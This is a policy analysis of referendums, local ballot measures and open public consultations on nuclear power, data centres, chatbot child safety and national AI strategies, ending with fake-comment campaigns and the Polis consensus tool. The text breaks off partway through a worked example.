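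On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, a margin of less than one percentage point, according to the plant's *the year 1978*. Turnout was 64%. *The AAI-Page* (1998), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, calls it the first binding national referendum on nuclear energy anywhere. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. Fewer than 30,000 votes separated the two sides, so this may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed on and won a larger majority the following year.

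The vote stopped only one law, but parliament went further that December and prohibited nuclear electricity. Supporters of the plant tried for years to reverse the ban. The plant's owners gave up in March 1985, a year before Chernobyl ended the argument. By then the project had cost the equivalent of €1.02 billion, according to Zwentendorf power plant's *after the referendum*. Electricity companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr. Voters had in part been choosing between the risk of a reactor and the certainty of coal smoke, though nobody had asked them to weigh the two. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law.

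Sweden's politicians called their referendum after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Six reactors were then running, and six more were finished or under construction. The parties wrote three options, called lines, for the vote on 23 March 1980. Line 1, which the conservative Moderates supported, would use all 12 reactors and phase them out as renewable sources became available. Line 2, from the Social Democrats and Liberals, added energy savings and public ownership to the same plan. Line 3 would keep only the six running reactors, close them within ten years and ban uranium mining.

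According to Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*, Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 won 38.7% and Line 1 won 18.9%, while 3.3% of voters left the paper blank. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written within two weeks of the vote, adds Lines 1 and 2 and reports that Swedes accepted an expansion of nuclear power by 58% to 39%. By the same figures, nearly 97% voted to end nuclear power eventually. No line offered to keep it for good, so people who wanted that had to vote for a phase-out.

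Folkkampanjen, the Swedish campaign against nuclear power, says the referendum originally offered two choices, a slow stop and a quick one, and that the Social Democrats added a second slow option to split the vote when opinion moved towards the quick stop. But a second slow option would divide the slow-stop vote, which should have helped Line 3, the quick stop, to finish first. The extra option more likely helped the Social Democrats by letting their voters accept the reactors without siding with the Moderates.

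The referendum was advisory, though the party leaders had promised to respect it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* reported at the time. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. All 12 reactors were running by 1985. Parliament abandoned the 2010 deadline in 1997, though the government forced two reactors to close, in 1999 and 2005. Parliament later allowed companies to replace old reactors, and since 2024 it has allowed more than ten reactors and construction on new sites. Owners shut four others largely because the reactors were losing money, and six still operate.

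Officials could carry out the Austrian vote immediately by leaving a nuclear plant switched off. Swedish voters endorsed a promise that several later parliaments would have to keep, at growing cost, after the accident had faded from memory. Any referendum to slow AI development "until it is safe" would have the same weakness as the Swedish one, because a future government would decide when AI was safe.

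### The data-centre votes of 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 measures that supported data centres (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
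| Partial ban, often on large centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Vote required on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Advisory vote against development | 2 | Illinois |
| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| **Defeated** | | |
| Advisory vote in favour of development | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
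| Rezoning of land for industry | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Permission to build on a particular site | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |

Other trackers counted slightly differently; Redbud Consulting, which follows ballot measures, found 45. Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development overall, and that in Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion centre, 78% voted to ban large data centres.

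These towns aren't a random sample of the country. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, which happen only where somebody has already organised against a project, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Nine of the 41 were advisory. Still, voters also rejected all 13 questions that favoured data centres, and national polls found that majorities opposed data centres in their area, so it is hard to attribute the result to organised minorities.

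Six earlier votes in 2026 went the same way. One was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus with OpenAI and Oracle. In April, 66% of voters backed a measure requiring city leaders to get voter approval before offering developers tax incentives of $10 million or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026). Some campaigners also pursued ballot measures because they were frustrated with elected officials. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, opponents of data centres around the country turned to local measures, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState.

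The exception on 3 November was Harwood, where voters rejected Swartz's measure by 325 to 105. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large future projects of any kind. The $3 billion centre already under construction there would have gone ahead regardless, and the mayor said the vote was not a referendum on data centres, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian account of Business Insider's interviews. But a councillor warned that if the measure passed, the developer might try to take its site out of the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

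On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, gave data centres a clearer victory. The city council had unanimously agreed to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion centre by the developer Serverfarm, and to cut the centre's property tax by 65% for 30 years. The city would not have to repay the bonds. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 65% of voters approved the deal, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). About 1,006 of the town's more than 9,000 residents voted.

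Both towns voted after construction had begun, when residents could see that they might lose future jobs and tax revenue. That may explain the results, though two cases are weak evidence and Austrians rejected a plant that was already finished. Mandan votes on 15 December on a ban that would affect a proposed $3.4 billion project (Bismarck Source, *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban*, 2026). Construction there has not started, so the vote will be a useful comparison.

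### Who paid for the campaigns

Mother Jones quotes a claim by Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the centres, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. There is no breakdown to check the figure against, but reports from individual towns suggest that the opponents had much less money. Residents of Ottawa received mailers from Defend U.S., a political fund based in Virginia, and saw large billboards on the interstate calling for a no vote. Nobody has established who paid for the billboards, according to O’Shea Becker in *National political action committees pour money into Kansas data center politics*. Ottawa United went door to door. In Harwood, Swartz paid for the campaign himself, and the regional chamber of commerce answered each of his mailers with one of its own.

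The industry lost in Ottawa despite its spending, perhaps because most residents had made up their minds and volunteers could reach them in person. Spending matters more in a statewide campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig-economy companies spent $200 million on a California measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and they won.

Companies can also spend money in a town without campaigning. Serverfarm gave $150,000 to Clarksville's schools in the months before the vote, about $150 for every ballot cast, and opened an office there. Debra Hobbs, a former state legislator who helped force the vote, thought this had won people over. Campaign-finance figures would not include such gifts, even if the gifts persuade more people than a mailer does.

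### What a 25-megawatt cap decides

The November measures, particularly in the Midwest, most often capped how much electricity a data centre could use, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review. That is enough for about 20,000 American homes. The proposed campus that prompted Janesville's measure would use 800 megawatts. A cap in this range allows what most people think of as a normal data centre and excludes the giant ones that serve AI companies. Critics say that power demand is hard to measure and that the number is based on outdated figures for the size of a typical centre. Mandan's organisers borrowed the number because petitions elsewhere had not faced a big legal challenge. That is a sensible reason for a small group facing a rich developer, but it is not much evidence that 25 megawatts is the right limit.

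Other measures set different triggers for a vote. Grove City now requires one on any project that would cover more than 50 acres, use more than 20 megawatts or take more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville's measure applies to projects costing more than $450 million on the site of a former car factory.

These votes decide where developers may build, at least for a while. Ottawa's ban lasts ten years, and during that time only voters, not the city commission, can repeal or change it. State law may protect projects that already have approval, so a ban can come too late to stop the data centre that prompted it. In Ottawa, the commission had already cancelled its contract with the developer in September.

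Local votes have much less control over power and water. A town can refuse a data centre and still share a grid or a river with one built in the next county. Jessica Christopher, who drafted Ottawa's law, suggested distributing 25-megawatt centres among neighbouring towns. This would spread the noise and tax revenue but leave total electricity demand unchanged. State officials decide most of what households pay for electricity. In Arkansas, legislators were angry that customers of the utility Entergy would pay extra for power plants serving a Google data centre. The day after the Clarksville vote, a state senator filed a bill to make data centres pay the full cost of their power.

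These votes decide nothing directly about the safety of AI models, because none of the 41 measures set conditions on how developers test a model or what it may do. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that some opponents did object to AI itself, because it might replace workers or even, as some technology executives warn, kill everyone. The ballots didn't let voters give their reasons, so a vote against noise counted the same as a vote against superintelligence. People in Ottawa can also use a model trained in another state just as well as one trained locally.

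Enough local bans might slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* says the effects on capacity could be substantial. People who want more time to make AI safe might welcome that, but a cap on electricity applies equally to carefully tested models and reckless ones, and to training AI and storing hospital records. It also rewards companies that already run data centres, whose sites National Law Review expects to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build.

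### Children and chatbots in California

California's fight over chatbots came closer to letting a large electorate vote on an AI safety measure, meaning a rule on how a system must behave. In autumn 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April, campaigned for Assembly Bill 1064. According to ArcaMax, it would have barred companies from releasing companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, if the chatbots could harm a child by encouraging self-harm or talking about sex. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October and signed a milder bill that required chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to a machine.

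A week after the veto, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had co-sponsored the failed bill, filed an initiative that reused much of its language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. A governor can't veto a law that voters pass. In December OpenAI responded with its own initiative, which largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* explains that, under the terms of both initiatives, if both passed, the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore block the stronger rules by winning more votes for a milder measure that sounded similar, without persuading Californians to reject the stronger one.

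On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop their systems from simulating romance with children. It also banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media (2026) said that competing measures would have confused voters. But the merger dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using any chatbot capable of erotic conversation, along with a ban on smartphones in schools.

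Two other groups campaigning for child safety, CITED and Tech Oversight California, had worked on earlier California technology laws. They complained that the measure protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms" and might shield companies from liability for emotional distress. CITED's John Bennett said that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also objected that changing the law after voters passed it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. That is a serious problem because AI might do new kinds of harm within a year or two.

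Reports disagreed on how much the measure would have limited legislators. CalMatters said it would amend the state constitution, which was why Steve Padilla, the senator behind the milder 2025 law, wanted the legislature to handle the subject instead. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* described it as changing ordinary state law. The campaign needed 546,651 signatures, the number required for an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment needs over 300,000 more, so Ballotpedia is probably right.

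The joint measure never went to voters because the issue returned to the legislature. On 31 August legislators passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists the law's requirements. Companies must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing it, refer users in crisis to help and tell parents about a credible threat of self-harm. Children get protective settings that only a parent can change. Independent auditors report to the state attorney general, who also oversees a system for reporting incidents.

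Adam's Law went further than the January deal. It requires a risk assessment before each new or substantially changed chatbot goes on sale, while the joint measure called for one a year. It also lets families sue over some violations, while the joint measure left enforcement to the attorney general. The law is less strict in another respect than the vetoed bill, which would have kept potentially harmful chatbots off the market. Adam's Law instead makes companies liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against harmful conversations.

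The threat of a ballot measure almost certainly contributed to the result, but its effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI had opposed the 2025 bill and favoured a federal block on state AI laws. By January it was supporting a measure that it could not have defeated quietly in committee. Once it had publicly accepted age checks and independent audits, it would have struggled to tell legislators that these requirements were unworkable. But Raine's death and the lawsuit were already putting pressure on OpenAI and Newsom, and OpenAI had begun to negotiate over state laws more generally.

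Companies also shaped the final text. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary worked with the law's three authors and that representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon joined the talks. The law's requirements don't apply to Anthropic because it doesn't allow users under 18. OpenAI said its role was to explain how its models work and how chatbots differ from social media. A source familiar with the talks called some of them heated but would not say which points were in dispute, so outsiders can't tell what the companies won.

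Still, legislators had some advantages over the ballot campaign. They could hold hearings, compare drafts and amend the text after critics objected, and a later legislature can correct their mistakes more easily. Voters would have had to accept or reject a finished text that one advocacy group and one company had agreed on.

### Alexander Oldham and the question of who is a citizen

Some of the initiatives Californians filed that winter dealt directly with frontier AI development. According to CalMatters, one would have let a state commission slow or stop work on a model that its members suspected of posing a catastrophic risk to Californians. Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's small boat-charter business, filed two proposals for state watchdogs to hold AI companies to their promises, including the secure release of advanced models. He had no campaign behind him and said he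 wrote the proposals with help from chatbots.

The attorney general's office cleared the proposals for signature gathering, which typically costs millions of dollars in California. Oldham told Politico that he had never meant to run a serious campaign and only wanted people to see the idea. According to SFist, OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and that his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked California's campaign-finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, to investigate.

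Oldham said he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years and that her job was a coincidence. Anthropic denied any connection with the measures, said it opposed them and called the complaint an apparent personal attack on its employee. Oldham then withdrew both proposals, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Companies use sympathetic individuals as fronts, and a proposal to regulate frontier developers could help one developer at another's expense. On the same day, a mother whose son had worked at OpenAI and later died filed a separate measure for a coalition with anonymous backers. But the published evidence against Oldham consists of family connections, and it includes no sign that anyone paid him or wrote his text. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who care enough about AI to draft a law will often have a relative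 in the industry.

Campaign finance rules are poorly suited to a case like this, because they track money and Oldham had spent almost none. Ottawa's billboards were a much larger attempt to influence a vote, and their sponsor remains unknown. Requiring everyone who files or campaigns on a measure to declare who wrote and paid for their material would catch a hidden sponsor more reliably than searching through a filer's relatives. It would also leave the questioning to a regulator. In Oldham's case, the company his proposals would have restrained investigated him, and he gave up before anyone had collected a signature.

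## Open consultations, from GM crops to national AI strategies

In an open consultation, people answer in their own words while an authority is still deciding. That suits complicated questions about AI safety better than a ballot measure, where voters can only accept or reject a finished text. But the answers don't bind the authority, and the people who respond may be very unlike the rest of the public.

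### From question to decision

Officials write the questions, which largely determine what people can usefully say, then announce the consultation and set a deadline. People who hear about it and care enough send answers, which staff or software sort into themes. The authority then makes its decision and may explain how the answers affected it.

As with petitions, people choose whether to respond to a consultation, which statisticians call self-selection. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 strongly oppose a project and the other 9,000 don't mind it. If one in ten opponents writes to the council, and one in 200 of the others does, the council receives 100 letters from opponents and 45 from everyone else. Opponents are 10% of the town but 69% of the letter-writers. A bigger response wouldn't necessarily help, because ten times as many letters from each side would leave the share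 at 69%.

Self-selection matters less when officials want information than when they want to measure opinion. A farmer who reports that a crop trial has contaminated the next field gives officials useful information, even if that farmer is not typical. The responses become misleading when organisers or campaigners treat them as a poll.

### Britain's debate on GM crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It called the exercise "GM Nation?" and ran it alongside reviews of the science and the economics. Organisers held six regional meetings, which led to between 400 and 700 local ones, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Anyone could fill in a feedback form on paper or online. The debate had a budget of £500,000 and lasted about six weeks.

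*Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), from the campaign site GMWatch, reproduces a long extract from the official findings. People completed 36,557 forms, and 86% of respondents were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. In a random sample of answers to an open question, 54% of people never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances.

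The organisers knew that respondents had chosen to take part, so they compared them with the population and found a fairly close match on sex and a moderate surplus of people aged 35 to 64. They also checked 200 written answers for signs of an organised campaign. Three people had copied out the same list of ten questions for the government, and nothing else looked coordinated. Neither check could show whether respondents' views were typical, because people who request a form about GM crops may think very differently from others of the same age and sex.

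Independent evaluators led by Nick Pidgeon of the University of East Anglia provided a better test. They commissioned the polling firm MORI to interview 1,363 people, chosen to match the British population, in their homes just after the debate ended. Several of the questions closely resembled those on the forms, and Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results.

| Share agreeing that | Feedback forms | National survey |
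|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (forms: cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (forms: fewer chemicals) | 14% | 44% |

The people who filled in forms and the general public largely agreed on the possible dangers, but about half the public could imagine benefits, and hardly any of the people who filled in forms could. Overall, 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that public opinion was fragmented, with a good deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The forms may have missed much of this ambivalence, because people with mixed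 feelings have little reason to fill one in.

The organisers had also recruited ten small discussion groups of people with no strong connection to the subject, who met twice, two weeks apart. As members learned more, they became more worried, particularly about long-term effects on health, but also more convinced of the medical benefits. They wanted to delay GM crops, while just over half of those who answered the open question on the forms wanted them never to be grown. The organisers at first used these groups as evidence that the forms reflected the wider public, but played the claim down after Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised it in the journal Nature.

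One of the official report's main messages was that people's attitudes harden as they engage with GM issues. But Ipsos found that opposition across the country fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, mostly because more people took neither side. Both findings can be true, since most of the public never engaged with the debate.

The meetings had a similar problem. A representative of the Consumers' Association estimated that about 60% of the audience at the first one, in Birmingham, were campaigners, journalists, farmers, company staff and officials, according to GMWatch's *UK GM debate tense start*. CropGen, a lobby group funded by the biotechnology industry, complained that anti-GM organisations had arranged and chaired many local meetings. But the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming and took part in nearly 50 of them, said audiences had been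 determined to hear every side.

The government had never explained how it would use the answers. It had ruled out treating the debate as a referendum, and some participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that the evaluators agreed that government actions and statements at the time could have undermined the debate's credibility, and that they found the final report "over-hasty and under-resourced".

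In their March 2004 response, ministers refused GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. They mainly cited field trials, which had found that the way farmers managed the beet and rape harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. The outcome was close to the delay that the recruited groups had wanted, but the trials would probably have led to much the same decision without a public debate.

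Most people still thought debates of this kind would be useful for other new technologies. In the MORI survey, 34% thought they would be very useful and 43% fairly useful, according to Pidgeon's slides, *Perceptions and Public Policy* (2004). The share who wanted a personal say in decisions about GM food rose from 27% in 2002 to 45%.

### France's debate on nanotechnology

France's National Commission for Public Debate, a permanent body provided for by law, usually organises debates on projects such as motorways and railways. In 2009 seven ministries asked it to run one on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. It planned 17 public meetings in different cities between October 2009 and February 2010.

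Opponents set out to stop the meetings. The best known, a Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, used the slogan "to participate is to accept" and argued that the government had made its decision before asking anyone. Earlier in 2009 the government had announced a €70 million programme to turn nanotechnology research into industrial products, and Grenoble already had a large research centre for the field. Protesters shouted, chanted and unfurled banners until speakers gave up. The commission cut short or cancelled several meetings and moved parts of the debate online, where experts spoke without the public in the room.

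The protesters had a reasonable complaint, because the debate covered how to develop nanotechnology and control its risks when the state had already committed itself to developing it. But they dealt with it badly, because people who wanted stricter controls also lost their chance to speak, and they might have achieved something. Since 2013, France has required companies to declare the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute. The debate didn't prompt this requirement, since Parliament had adopted that aim in August 2009, two months before the first meeting. A consultation on the details of the requirement might have attracted less protest, because those were still undecided.

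### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, made a similar choice about what to ask when it invited comments on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. It took wider use of AI for granted and asked how to speed up safe adoption, attract investment, build public trust and help Canadian AI companies grow. One of the eight topics was safe AI and public trust, and another was security.

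More than 160 civil society organisations and experts signed an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), which called for an extension until February 2026 and a more representative expert task force. The signatories objected to the survey's emphasis on economic benefits and announced a boycott. The law professor Teresa Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. An industry association's staff can write a submission within a month, possibly before a volunteer group has met.

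The ministry still received a record response for one of its consultations. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% wrote as individuals. Among the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in technology. Of the 3,146 who gave an age group, 4% were under 25. Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live, accounted for 7.6% of those who gave a location. Around 8,000 participants left these questions about themselves blank, so nobody knows how well the whole group represented Canada's population.

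ISED sorted the answers with survey software and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and human reviewers checked the results. It described the outcome as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". Its standard was for the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category, which would allow about 6,500 errors in 64,600 answers. All four companies had an interest in Canada's AI policy. There is no evidence that their models favoured the companies, but ISED did not disclose its prompts, which makes this harder for outsiders to check.

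The resulting summary has almost no numbers. It records that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, but the technology news site BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that readers couldn't tell which respondents held that view, or how many. The same was true of worries about jobs, privacy and the environment.

BetaKit then searched the raw answers for key words. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports terms about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and terms about harms in 34.6%. Words about ethics were the most common group. The method is crude, because someone who writes that privacy rules are strangling business also uses the word "privacy", and questions about investment produce answers about investment. But harms came up nearly as often as economic benefits, which is striking because most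 of the topics concerned growth, skills and infrastructure.

Scassa found that the summary's conclusions differed from its account of what respondents wrote. In that account, respondents repeatedly call for meaningful regulation, penalties and strict liability laws. The conclusions mention clearer and more streamlined regulation, and describe a general consensus on certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She thought this a "rather convenient consensus" for a government that was probably already heading that way. Her colleague Michael Geist ran the task force's reports through two language models and argued that ISED had also softened disagreements among the experts.

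All three critics could do this work because ISED had published the raw data and the task force's reports. Scassa rightly thinks this should become standard practice. A language model's summary can look scientific while hiding dozens of choices about categories and emphasis, and the best protection is to let others repeat the analysis. Publishing the data doesn't replace an explanation from the ministry, though. When BetaKit asked how officials had weighted the answers, the minister's spokesperson referred it to the published summary and data.

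The boycotters ran their own People's Consultation on AI, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association announced in January 2026 in *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026). It accepted submissions until 15 March and, unlike ISED's consultation, asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how. The organisers later forwarded the submissions to the government. Their consultation was as self-selecting as the official one, probably in the opposite direction. Another drawback of the boycott was that it kept some of the government's most committed critics out of the official data, where BetaKit would have counted them.

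### California's lottery among volunteers

California tried to build some discussion into its consultation. Its Engaged California programme had begun by asking survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires what they needed to rebuild. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, the programme ran a questionnaire on AI that was open to every resident, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). People described how AI affected their work, how they expected it to affect the economy and what the government should do. The state then drew lots among participants who had volunteered for small online discussions, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

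Drawing lots makes the discussion groups fairer, but California could draw only from people who had already answered a government questionnaire about AI. Citizens' assemblies usually invite randomly chosen households, so they also reach people who would never have come across the questionnaire. California's officials had a dashboard that, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, showed which regions and industries were missing, but it could not show which opinions were missing.

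More than 2,700 Californians took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, or roughly one in every 14,500 residents. Governor Gavin Newsom published the findings on 13 October. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box". Participants raised safety even though the questionnaire asked mainly about jobs.

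California also used language models to sort comments, with more safeguards than ISED disclosed. In an earlier round with state employees, researchers defined the categories before giving the comments to a model and recorded every prompt so others could audit the work. They also dropped a plan to rank the ideas because the data couldn't support a ranking, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation.

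The state made only modest promises about using the findings. An executive order of 21 May told departments to use them "to the extent practicable", which leaves each department to decide what is practicable. In October the governor's office promised that the findings would help guide policy, and listed several AI laws that the findings would add to. Newsom had signed all of those laws before he published the findings.

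Five weeks later he announced much stronger proposals. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Participants who wanted companies to answer for harm would probably approve. But Newsom had commissioned the work from a group of experts in September, after the summer's security failures, and they could have learned little from a questionnaire about jobs about when to shut down a model. The two reports are broadly in agreement, but there is no good evidence that one influenced the other.

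### Britain's rules for AI in healthcare

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, combined an open call for evidence with other methods when it gathered views on AI in healthcare for an independent commission that is advising on new rules. The call drew 760 responses from people and institutions, according to MHRA (2026). The regulator also used polling, surveys and lessons from its own programme for trying out medical AI, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The Health Foundation, a charity, ran sessions in which members of the public discussed the subject at length, and a coalition of patient groups sought out people whom such exercises usually miss.

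These methods make up for each other's weaknesses. An open call can turn up a hospital's experience with a faulty diagnostic tool, which a poll would miss. A poll can show whether the worry is widespread, and a long discussion can show whether people still hold it after hearing about the benefits. GM Nation had the same elements, but the evaluators, not the organisers, commissioned its national survey. Pidgeon and colleagues recommended making such surveys a standard part of any consultation that tries to measure public attitudes.

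Contributors strongly supported continued monitoring of AI tools after hospitals start using them. They also expected safety checks, transparency and human oversight, and wanted patients to benefit without long delays. These wishes are sensible but broad, and it is harder to decide how much delay to accept for how much checking. The MHRA has a great advantage over ISED and California's programme office because it already regulates medical devices, including software, so a recommendation from the commission has a fairly short route to a binding rule. In June the commission planned to publish its recommendations later that summer.

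### Fake comments, with and without AI

The people running an open consultation can't assume that each response comes from a different person, or from a person at all. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 after an investigation that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

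The largest broadband companies funded a campaign that was responsible for about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms instead attached names and addresses from elsewhere to comments that those people had never seen. This was astroturfing, in which an interest group makes a paid campaign look like spontaneous public action. Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, and one 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million of them using software that invented names. Three of the marketing firms paid penalties totalling $4.4 million. The investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

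The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017. The number of people who make a point has no legal weight in US rule-making, so in principle the 18 million fake comments changed nothing, but both camps had cited the totals as proof of public support. A later Stanford analysis by Ryan Singel excluded form letters and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 unique comments opposed repeal. Those comments came from people who cared enough to write their own, so they are also weak evidence of what the average American thought.

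Investigators could find many of the 2017 fakes because they repeated the same sentences, a clue that language models remove. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal website received. Volunteers Weiss asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. He then told the government which comments were his so that officials could remove them.

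Commercial campaigns have since taken up the method. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. In 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns. The regulator's staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three replied that they had not written the comments. Three replies are too few to show how many of the comments were fake, and board members had other reasons to vote no, including the cost to households. But the vote was close enough that the comments may have affected the result.

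A Californian bill, SB 1159, addresses this danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank whose Californian branch works with the state on Engaged California, sees the bill as a complement to the state's use of AI in consultations. It argues that the case for sorting public comments with AI fails if the comments are not genuine.

Rejecting every comment that a model helped to write would be a mistake, because someone who speaks little English, or has never written to an official, may use a chatbot to make a sincere point. An agency can instead check whether real people meant to send the comments, by asking senders to confirm by email or phone or by contacting a random sample. These checks deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an AI company employee who wants to describe a safety failure, so an agency could accept anonymous evidence but leave it out of any count.

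Comments take staff time to read even when their number carries no legal weight. Government Technology reports that California's environmental agency has a backlog of unexamined public comments and that the state is developing tools to work through it. If agencies use AI to read comments that campaigns used AI to write, many reworded versions of one argument could make it look like a major theme. Readers of a summary without numbers, like Canada's, would be unlikely to notice.

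### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis is free software designed to find what opposing groups have in common, whereas most consultations report which side is larger. A small team in Seattle began developing it in 2012. Participants write short statements, such as "Companies should report serious AI incidents within a day", and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They can't reply to a statement, so arguments can't escalate, but anyone who thinks a statement is badly worded can write a better one.

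The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in their votes as possible, so people who vote alike end up close together. It then divides the map into groups, usually two to five. The groups come entirely from the votes, so nobody has to declare a party or an age.

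Polis then scores each statement for "group-aware consensus". For each group, it adds one to the number of people who agreed and two to the number who voted, including those who passed, and divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the groups' results together. The additions stop a few votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group's result is 2/3 instead of 1. If nobody in the group has voted, it is 1/2.

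Suppose a consultation on AI has a group of 100 people and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 100 | Group of 50 | All 150 people | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 agree | 30 agree | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |
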